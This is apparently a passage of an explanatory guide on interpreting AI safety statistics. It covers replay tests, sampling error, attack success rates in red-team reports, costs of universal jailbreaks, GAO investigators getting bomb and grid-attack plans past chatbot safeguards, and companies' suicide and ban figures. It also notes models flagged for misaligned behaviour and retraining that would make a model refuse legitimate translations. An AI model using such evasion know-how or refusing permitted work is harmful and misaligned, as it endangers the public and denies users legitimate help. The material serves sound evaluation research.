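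OpenAI now uses replays in its release reports. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 card has a section of forecasts. For GPT-6 Astra, the company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because an unreleased model with real tools could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. In one version, the imitating model could also consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model that was asked to pick the real run out of a pair then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to guessing.

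Outside researchers can try the same method with public conversations. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to detect large differences between models but not to rank similar ones.

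### How much of a change is chance

Even if a company finds every failure and labels it correctly, the monthly count will vary by chance. When failures are rare and independent, the count typically varies by about its square root, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side. For 200 failures, the square root is about 14, so an unchanged system receiving the same requests could plausibly produce anywhere from roughly 172 to 228.

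The rise of 120 failures in month two has an interval of about plus or minus 45, so it is unlikely to be chance. The dip of 20 in month three has an interval of plus or minus 49, so it could be chance. The fall in the failure rate from 4% to 1% is far too large to be chance. The ten unprompted failures are so few that even a jump to 20 the next month could be chance.

These intervals are too narrow if the failures are not independent. If 20 people each found a working trick and used it ten times, the 200 failures amount to 20 independent events, and the interval grows to about plus or minus 88. Counting the people as well as the failures would reveal this. The intervals also don't include the judge's errors, which more data will not average out.

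Ratios between very small numbers can look dramatic. In the OpenAI study, extremist content rose 17.9-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the GPT-5 rate was 0.1 per 100,000 replies, which must be based on only a few answers. When a category has no failures, a ratio can't be calculated, so Williams and colleagues add half a failure to the count and one to the number of replies. This adjustment adds no evidence, and if a sample of *n* replies has no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

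Random samples are a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In the invented month, reviewers reading 4,000 random conversations would expect to find fewer than one of the 210 failures. *Stratified sampling* works better because reviewers read a larger share of the conversations where failures are likely, then correct for the imbalance. Say a classifier marks 10,000 conversations as risky, and 190 of the failures are among them. Reading 2,000 of these should turn up about 38 failures. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 190, plus or minus about 54.

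The other 2,000 readings go to the 990,000 conversations that the classifier considered safe. These contain 20 failures, and the readers will probably find none. Finding none would also be consistent with nearly 1,500 failures. If they did find one, the estimate for this group would be 495. Stratified sampling gives a good estimate of the failures that the classifier can detect, but almost no information about the rest. Changing the classifier between months makes this worse, because failures may move from the well-sampled group into the sparsely sampled one.

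### When the detector or the policy changes

So far the three months have assumed perfect labels. Now suppose that month one's request classifier had missed 5,000 softly worded harmful requests, and that five of the ten "unprompted" failures were answers to them. The company installs a better classifier, and in the next month exactly the same things happen:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
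| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Failures on harmful requests | 200 | 205 |
| Failure rate on harmful requests | 2% | 1.4% |
| Unprompted failures | 10 | 5 |
| Delivered failures | 210 | 210 |

The company could announce, incorrectly in each case, that attacks had risen by half, that its system had become much better at resisting them, and that unprompted failures had halved.

A more sensitive judge of answers raises both failure rates without changing the number of requests. A stricter policy can change all four numbers in the equation, because it reclassifies some harmless requests as harmful and some safe answers as failures.

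Published series have several breaks of this kind. OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, so the new score doesn't continue either old one. It also renamed "violence" to "gore" but kept the test the same, so that series does continue, although a program that matches columns by name would treat it as new. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because it uses better graders and updated sets of queries.

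Sometimes a score falls because the test doesn't match the policy. The share of safe answers in OpenAI's "hate" test dropped from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. An automatic alert would have reported a regression, and retraining the model to raise the score would have taught it to refuse legitimate translations.

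The best fix is to relabel the old answers with the new detector. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's scores on the hard prompts this way after OpenAI's graders changed. Rerunning the old model is less reliable because the deployed version may have changed since. The comparison figures in the GPT-6 Astra card come from the latest versions of OpenAI's older models, and OpenAI notes that they may differ from the figures published at launch.

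If the company has deleted the old conversations, it can run both classifiers for the same month and publish both results. In the example, the new classifier finds 1.5 times as many harmful requests as the old one. Multiplying the earlier months by 1.5 to join the two series would assume that the old classifier always missed the same share. If attackers had gradually learned to avoid detection by wording their requests more softly, the adjustment would overstate the early months and hide part of the real rise. It is safer to leave a visible gap in the chart at the date of the change, with both figures for the shared month, than to draw a smooth line.

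## Reading attack success rates in red-team reports

Companies and outside researchers run *red teams*, groups of people or programs that attack a system on purpose, to find weaknesses before users do. A red team usually reports its result as an attack success rate. The testers choose the attacks and how often to try each one, so the rate depends on their choices as well as on the system.

An attack success rate also depends on whether the report divides by tries, goals or testers. Suppose ten testers attack a chatbot. Each has ten goals, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and makes 20 tries at each goal. Sixty of the 2,000 tries succeed, a rate of 3%. Those 60 tries achieve 30 of the 100 goals (30%), and nine of the ten testers (90%) get at least one forbidden answer.

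| Divide by | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single tries | 60 of 2,000 | 3% |
| Attack goals | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Attackers | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The 3% is the chance that a single message works. The 30% is the share of the forbidden material that attackers could extract with 20 tries per goal, and the 90% is the share of attackers who extracted any of it. All three figures are correct, so a company could publish the 3% and a critic the 90%, and both would be telling the truth.

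Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published attack success rates, despite the name, count goals rather than attacks. A reader therefore needs to know how many tries the testers had at each goal. Many of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed defined the rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out the calculation.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they meet two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*: both rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A drug trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The second is *measurement validity*: each test must measure its quantity accurately. Tests fail this condition if a set of "harmful"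 requests includes harmless questions, or if the judge makes more errors on one model than on another.

To check the first condition, a reader has to know what counted as success, which goals the attackers had, and what conditions they worked under, including their knowledge, resources and number of tries. If any of these differs, the two rates may measure different things. For instance, the misuse figures on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker are for attackers allowed one attempt, so they can't be compared with a rate for attackers allowed 50.

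Suppose a red team has ten attacks and 100 goals, and each attack works on a different ten goals. The best single attack has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can use all ten meets every goal, a rate of 100%. Researchers have used the same name, "Top-1", for both calculations. If the testers developed their attacks on the same goals they later used to score them, the rate may overstate how well the attacks would work on new goals.

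Attack success rates are also hard to compare across kinds of harm. A model may fail more often on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests in the test were easier to get past it. Researchers seldom try to make the requests equally difficult across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison would make sense if the requests in each category came from what real users ask, because the rates would then measure how often the model fails on each kind of request in practice.

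### How repeated tries raise the rate

The number of tries can affect an attack success rate more than the quality of the attack does. Let *p* be the chance that one try at a goal succeeds, and *K* the number of tries.

1. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*.
2. If the tries are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ.
3. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so:

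**chance of meeting the goal = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ**

If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries (*p* = 0.01), the probability that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries (*K* = 392) is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method had a success rate of 0.89 against a Llama 2 model, compared with 0.31 for an established rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Their method collected 392 answers for each goal, a scoring program picked the most promising one, and the judge ruled on that. The rival method got a single answer per goal. If all goals were equally hard, a 0.6% chance of success per answer would be enough to produce a rate of 0.89 over 392 answers. The new method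 may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would give the rival 392 answers per goal too.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition achieves without any attack method. They sent the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues, undisguised, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Chu's team had reported a success rate of 31% with one answer per request. When Chouldechova's team collected 50 answers per request, at a setting that makes answers vary a lot, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in Chu's study had scored 88% with about 50 chances per request, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

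The comparison between 0.83 and 0.88 is rough, because the two teams used different judges. Many of the 160 requests also broke no clear rule, so 0.83 is not the share of dangerous requests that the model answered. But the comparison shows that a new attack method needs a baseline of plain requests with the same number of tries, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the method or the repetition produced the result.

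The formula applies to one goal at a time, and using it on an average rate can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two models tested on the same 100 goals could each give a harmful answer on 20% of single tries. If the first model always complies with 20 of the goals and never with the other 80, its attack success rate stays at 20% after any number of tries. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with each goal on each try, an attacker who makes 50 tries per goal will achieve practically all of them.

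Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most extreme settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings made the answers more varied. More variation made success less likely for many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost no chance before, and a small chance on each try can make success probable over 49 tries. A report should therefore measure both the one-try and many-try rates, since neither can be worked out from the other.

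*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards, includes a baseline of plain requests. The researchers sent each of 360 harmful requests to each of four models ten times, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Grok's rate per request is 4.2%, but its rate per try could be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.2%, because each of the 15 requests may have had between one and ten harmful replies.

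They also report how often the provider blocked a request before the model produced anything. The provider blocked 100% of requests to Claude in every category, so Claude's score of zero reflects the provider's filter rather than the model's behavior.

### Proving that a failure is possible

Some red teams look for an example of a failure rather than trying to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such an example to an existence proof in mathematics. One example is enough to refute a claim that a system can't fail in a certain way. A team with this goal will sensibly spend its time where it expects to succeed, so its success rate is a poor estimate of anything beyond its own attempts.

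The covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office are of this kind. In spring 2026, GAO investigators triggered safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got past them every time. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. They obtained a plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

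Each test therefore produced both blocked attempts and a failure. GAO's summary gives no message counts, but suppose an investigator sent 60 messages, the service blocked 25, and one of the others produced the missing part of the plan. The company's dashboard would show 25 attacks stopped and one delivered failure, a failure rate of under 2% per message. GAO would record one attacker, who succeeded. Both records would be accurate, although the blocks only delayed this attacker.

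GAO succeeded on all four platforms it tested, but this doesn't show that attacks on these platforms always succeed. The investigators were persistent and were not a random sample of the people who attack chatbots. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Even if the four tests had been a random sample of attacks, four successes would be consistent with a true rate as low as 40%. Readers can't use the tests to rank the platforms either, because GAO tried only one of the two scenarios on each platform, and any difference between two platforms might have come from the scenario.

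GAO's evidence is stronger than most attack success rates in one respect. Its investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was good enough to plan and carry out an attack, whereas a typical judge reads only the answer. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms had put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. This is useful evidence of how much the answers would help an attacker, which a success rate cannot measure.

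### The cost of a reliable break

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable attack. Timm and colleagues call an attack "universal" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. A program put together 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 from the same stock.

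| Model | Random attacks that were universal in at least one field | Expert's attacks that were | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The two middle columns show why the share of attacks that succeed is hard to interpret. Grok's rate is 6.3% or 77%, depending on who chose the attacks. The cost per reliable break also depends on which attacks were chosen, but it at least measures something an attacker cares about and includes the failed attempts that a success rate per goal leaves out.

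The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal attacks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one such attack and stops after finding it:

**cost ≈ price per try × attacks tested before one works × tries per attack**

This attacker first tests each attack on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and retests the rest on about 100 requests to confirm that they work. The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick exploit a single weakness, which is harder to find by chance than at least one of ten different weaknesses.

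The dollar figure depends heavily on these assumptions. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, which appears to be the simple average. The second method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick test. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models stayed the same. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence of how the safeguards rank than of what a break would cost.

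When testers find no universal attack, they can only give a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average. FAR.AI puts the cost of that at more than $14,000. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This is slightly too strong, because the calculation concerns an average and a lucky attacker might succeed on the first try. The random search also found no universal attack for biological weapons on any of the four models, so all four have the same bound there, and a customer worried only about biology could not use these costs to choose between them.

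The 75% threshold also excludes some failures. An attack that works on half the requests in a field doesn't count, although someone planning a crime may need only one answer. This helps explain how GAO got attack plans from Claude and ChatGPT a few months before FAR.AI found no universal attack on newer models from the same companies. GAO needed only one plan per platform, and its investigators could respond to each refusal. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they are too expensive to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The companies may also have improved their safeguards between the two tests.

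The cost covers only what the provider charges for the messages. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it doesn't include working time or accounts lost to bans. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so an attacker could spend $58 on a method that reliably produces instructions that don't work.

### From a test rate to a risk

Neither a success rate nor a cost shows how much harm a system is likely to do. That also depends on how many people attack it, how long they persist and how serious the results are.

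Persistence alone can greatly change how many attackers succeed. If 1,000 people each attack a system once, with a 1% chance of success, about 10 will succeed. If they each try 50 times and the tries are independent, about 395 will succeed at least once, even though the test rate is still 1%. A provider that suspends accounts after a few attempts could prevent most of those successes without changing the model, although GAO's investigators also got past suspensions.

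Most benchmarks also ignore severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure. By that measure, a model that insults five users out of 100 scores the same as one that gives five users out of 100 instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The tests in 68% of the benchmarks each consist of a single message and reply, so they would miss an attack like GAO's that continued after a refusal.

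Yu and colleagues propose multiplying three numbers:

**expected harm = failure rate in the test × how often the situation occurs × severity of each case**

They illustrate the first two with refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the frequency of each topic in the WildChat conversations. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Topic | Test requests not refused | Share of real messages | Product |
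|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 50% | 5.93% | 3.0% |
| Violence and extremism | 51% | 0.79% | 0.40% |
| Hate and toxicity | 32% | 0.14% | 0.045% |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.05% | 0.009% |

The model did about equally badly on the first two topics in the test, but by this estimate users would encounter failures seven times as often on the first. These estimates are probably far from the true rates, because the calculation assumes that ordinary users' messages are as hard to handle as the test requests and that every message on a topic asks for something forbidden. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample, and they offer the result only as a rough indication of how much frequency matters.

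Their second example adds severity. It estimates what copyright violations might cost a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day:

1. The service receives 3.65 million messages a year. In WildChat, about 1% of messages used well-known attack patterns, which would mean about 35,000 attacks.
2. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright attacks in one test, so about 200 of these attacks would succeed.
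3. In the US there is about one copyright lawsuit for every 500 takedown notices. If each success carried the same risk, the service would face about 0.4 lawsuits a year.
4. A typical court award is about $32,000, for an expected loss of about $13,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues round the annual loss to the nearest power of ten, $10,000, which is as much precision as the inputs allow. They point out that most attacks have nothing to do with copyright, and that some people get copyrighted text just by asking for it. The estimate depends most on the size of the award, which ranges from $345 to $2.9 million in their paper. Across that range, the annual loss would run from about $140 to $1.2 million, whereas halving the model's failure rate would only halve the loss. Their "typical" award is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. A few enormous awards make the average higher, so the expected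 loss should be higher too.

Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that calculations of this kind may not suit AI because failures come from complicated interactions between people and systems rather than from parts that break at a known rate. They reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk. This defence seems reasonable as long as nobody reports the result as a measurement. In the copyright example, the exercise is useful because it shows that the company should find out more about likely awards before it pays for a more precise attack success rate.

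A failure rate measured in testing may overstate or understate the risk in live use. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on that risk, since tests cover only some of the ways a system can fail. Dziemian and colleagues, by contrast, consider their competition results an upper bound. Each view fits its own kind of test. A red team may try harder than almost any real user and still miss a method that a criminal later discovers, so a report should explain whether its rate is more likely to be too high or too low.

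### What a report has to state

A reader can use an attack success rate only if the report also describes the test. For the invented red team at the start of this section, the description might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Successes by each denominator | 60 of 2,000 tries, 30 of 100 goals, 9 of 10 testers |
| Tries allowed, and when testers stopped | 20 tries at every goal, including after a success |
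| Source of the goals | 100 requests, each with the policy clause that a full answer would break |
| How testers matched attacks to goals | Free choice for each goal; no practice on these goals beforehand |
| The attackers | Ten contractors with two days each and no inside knowledge |
| The system | Model version, date and settings; all filters on; blocks counted as failed tries |
| The judge | Two people read every answer; nobody checked whether the instructions would work |
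| Baseline | The same goals as plain requests, 20 tries each: 4 of 100 met |
| Uncertainty | 30% of goals, plus or minus 9 percentage points |
| Severity | 26 of the 30 goals minor, 4 serious |
| What the rate is for | Comparison with the next version under the same conditions, not a forecast of live failures |

The testers should also save the result of every try. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because earlier studies' data was not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. With a full record, someone who needs the rate after five tries instead of 20 can calculate it without repeating the test.

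## Reading company figures from live use

Companies hold the conversations that would show how often ordinary users ask for harmful material and how often they get it, which a red team can't find out. They publish figures about these conversations. Some are counts of what users send, some of what the model does in reply, and others of what the company does about it, such as blocking messages or banning accounts.

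OpenAI reports on what users bring, what the model does and what the company does. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimate still in use for what users bring, which is that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. On the model's behavior, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in a test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also uses AI judges to look for bad replies across millions of real conversations, quote the evidence and explain what went wrong. On the company's own actions, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two covert influence campaigns that OpenAI disrupted.

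A page of safety statistics may not include any figures on the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for January to June 2026, for example, has no count of harmful completions among its headline numbers, which are 620 government requests for non-content user data, 146 requests for content, 28 emergency requests, and the company's reports to the US child-safety tipline.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide

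The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the 0.15% by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. This is valid because both figures refer to users in a week. Multiplying the result by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure has a different denominator and a broader definition, so the two can't be combined to work out how many such messages each person sends. Two further estimates cover possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%). Because some users show more than one kind of sign, the share showing at least one lies between 0.15% and 0.37%, or about 1.2 to 3 million people.

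All these estimates depend on a detector that looks for something rare. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't give the detector's error rates. If the 0.15% were a raw count of flagged users, and the detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Counting the people the detector missed would raise the estimate.

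The compliance figures come from a separate test. OpenAI collected more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm that were likely to draw a bad answer, and an automated grader checked the replies against the company's guidelines. The version of GPT-5 from 15 August 2025 complied 77% of the time. The update of 3 October, which is also the subject of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), complied 91% of the time. OpenAI ran similar tests on the other two topics, estimated the change in live use, and asked clinicians to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o:

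| Topic | Non-compliant replies in the hard test | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in live use | Fall from GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The test and the live estimate nearly agree on suicide, but this may be luck, because the test shows a larger improvement than live use does on the other two topics. The clinicians' column can't resolve this because it starts from a different model. Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of the replies, so the difference between 91% and, say, 88% compliance is hard to interpret.

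### Why 0.15% times 9% is not the number of people harmed

Nine percent of 1.2 million is 108,000 people a week. This figure cannot be read as the number of people ChatGPT harms, or even as a reliable upper or lower limit on that number.

The biggest problem is that the 9% comes from conversations OpenAI selected because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI says error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic. If 5% of real conversations about suicide were as hard as the test, and the model failed on 9% of those and 0.5% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be about 0.9%, a tenth of the test figure.

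The units also differ, since the 0.15% is a share of people and the 9% is a share of test conversations. Someone in crisis may talk to ChatGPT many times in a week. If each of 20 independent conversations had a 9% chance of failure, that person would have an 85% chance of receiving at least one bad reply. Accounting for repeated conversations therefore raises the estimate, although correcting for the test's difficulty lowers it.

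The number of non-compliant replies also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. OpenAI rates replies on several safety conditions, so a failing reply might encourage someone to act, or it might be kind and sensible but leave out a helpline number. Some people who get a bad reply come to no harm. Others may come to harm but are not among the 1.2 million because their signs of distress were too faint for the detector.

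OpenAI could replace this guesswork by publishing the failure rates behind its estimated 65% fall in live failures. It must have had some estimate of the rate before and after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% are both 65%, but the first leaves people exposed to a failure rate 100 times as high. The company has since published live failure rates for sexual content and violent wrongdoing in its study of replayed conversations, so publishing such rates is feasible.

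### How news reports used the two figures

V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide*, a Sky News text, cites the 1.2 million and the 91% and infers that "tens of thousands of people" may be exposed to content that could make their mental health worse. This is the faulty multiplication, although 9% of 1.2 million is more than 100,000, not tens of thousands. The text draws this conclusion even though it mentions that the test conversations were "challenging".

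ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines, but that the company admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time. The article is wrong to present the 9%, which comes from a hard test, as the rate for real users, and to treat every kind of non-compliance as a missing referral.

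Patient Safety Learning's *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts* mixed up the categories by including suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%. OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning alone is about twice that. The Decoder's coverage was better because it presented the compliance figures as test results, gave the numbers of users separately, and warned that the categories overlap. However, it didn't mention that the suicide test used deliberately hard cases.

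OpenAI is partly responsible for the journalists' mistake. It listed the 0.15% and the 91% close together under one heading, and put its warning about the test several paragraphs earlier. Publishing a live failure rate beside the 0.15% would have made the mistake much less likely.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new estimate of how many show signs of distress. In August, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the earlier estimate of 0.15% to the new total and got 1.35 million people, cautioning that this depends on an accurate user count. The increase of 150,000 comes entirely from the growth in users. Nobody had published a new measurement of the share of users in crisis, which could have risen or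 fallen in the meantime.

The May 2026 update concerns danger signs that build up gradually. A request can look ordinary until the model reads it together with something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in another conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs in rare, serious cases, and keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on tests that imitate high-risk situations:

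| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, the old share was at most 67%, since the new one can't exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three-quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 65% fall from October 2025, which describes failures in live use.

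### A person in crisis is not an attacker

A user who writes that life isn't worth living hasn't asked for anything the policy forbids, so "harmful request" is the wrong label. Adding the 1.2 million people to a count of misuse would group them with fraudsters. Some people in crisis do ask for forbidden information, and those messages are harmful requests, but the log should still record that the person may need help. The labeller could do this in a separate field for signs of distress, filled in whether or not the request broke a rule.

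OpenAI responds to these groups differently. According to its *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT shows crisis resources to people in distress and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust, while people who try to use it to plan violence can lose access. A company that counted both groups as "violators" could improve its enforcement figures by banning people who needed support.

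The label can also influence who appears to be at fault. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT helped him explore ways to end his life. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. A log that recorded such a conversation only as a user violation would leave out the model's replies, which the family is complaining about.

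The answer also needs a different standard. A bare refusal is a safe response to a request for malware, but giving one to someone in crisis violates OpenAI's guidelines, which require the model to respond with care and guide the person towards help. A dashboard that measures safety by the refusal rate would still count it as a success.

Some failures occur outside the conversation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised alerts to parents. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. This sample is too small for a precise rate, but it shows that parents can't rely on the alerts for new accounts. A compliance rate for the model's replies would not reveal this, because the model could answer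 every message well while the alert system failed.

### Bans and disrupted campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Later OpenAI reports use other units. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two "clusters" of accounts, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one, and the October report covers two "operations". A network might have five accounts or 500, so adding these units together in a chart would mean very little.

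A ban comes after the model has answered. The Chinese accounts in the June report had used OpenAI's models to write social media comments and make images before the company banned them. Each disrupted campaign is a success for the investigators, but also evidence that the model and the filters let the campaign's requests through. The model did not necessarily fail each time. One cluster produced comments claiming that data centres raise families' electricity bills. An ordinary user could ask for the same comments, but this cluster broke the rules by running a covert campaign.

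The size of an influence campaign is a poor guide to how much the model contributed to it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian front organisation in Latin America published mostly original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. If one company bans fewer groups next year, they may have moved to another company's models.

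The number of bans also depends on how many investigators a company has and what they look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators for a time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but not for psychological distress, so the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. A count of distress cases published then would have been close to zero. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If a company doubled the size of such a team, enforcement could rise sharply without any change in users or the model. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million banned accounts.

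### Monitoring panels for cloud customers

Businesses that build on a rented model get their live figures from panels like the cloud and security dashboards described earlier. Each panel makes a different mistake likely:

| Panel | Does it separate input from output? | What an operator might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's guardrail metric | Yes, if the operator splits it by content source | More output blocks mean a worse model, when the filter has become stricter |
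| Azure's total of blocked requests | Not in the total, though the record of each request has both results | Every block is a harmful request from a user, when some may be the model's own completions |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor dashboard | Not in the headline counts, which cover prompts and responses together | Everything flagged but not blocked did harm, when the model may have refused |
| Netskope's headline widget | No | A rise means more use or more attacks, when the model has got worse |

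A total is especially bad at revealing a weaker model. The original system in the staged example received 10,000 harmful requests. Imagine that attackers send 10% fewer the next month, while an update doubles the model's failure rate and the filters work as before:

| | First month | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Input blocks | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Harmful completions | 600 (15% of 4,000) | 1,080 (30% of 3,600) |
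| Output blocks | 400 | 720 |
| **Total blocks** | **6,400** | **6,120** |
| **Delivered failures** | **200** | **360** |

Users received 80% more harmful answers, but an operator who sees only the 4% fall in the total may conclude that the service is slightly safer. With separate counts, the operator would see that input blocks fell by 10% and output blocks rose by 80%, and would have good reason to test the new model.

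Separate counts can still mislead. If the output filter had broken in the first month, output blocks would have dropped from 400 to zero and delivered failures would have risen to 600. The panel would have looked best when users were getting the most harmful material. Block counts exclude anything that all the filters missed, so an operator also has to read a sample of the answers that got through.

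### Prevalence and views on social media

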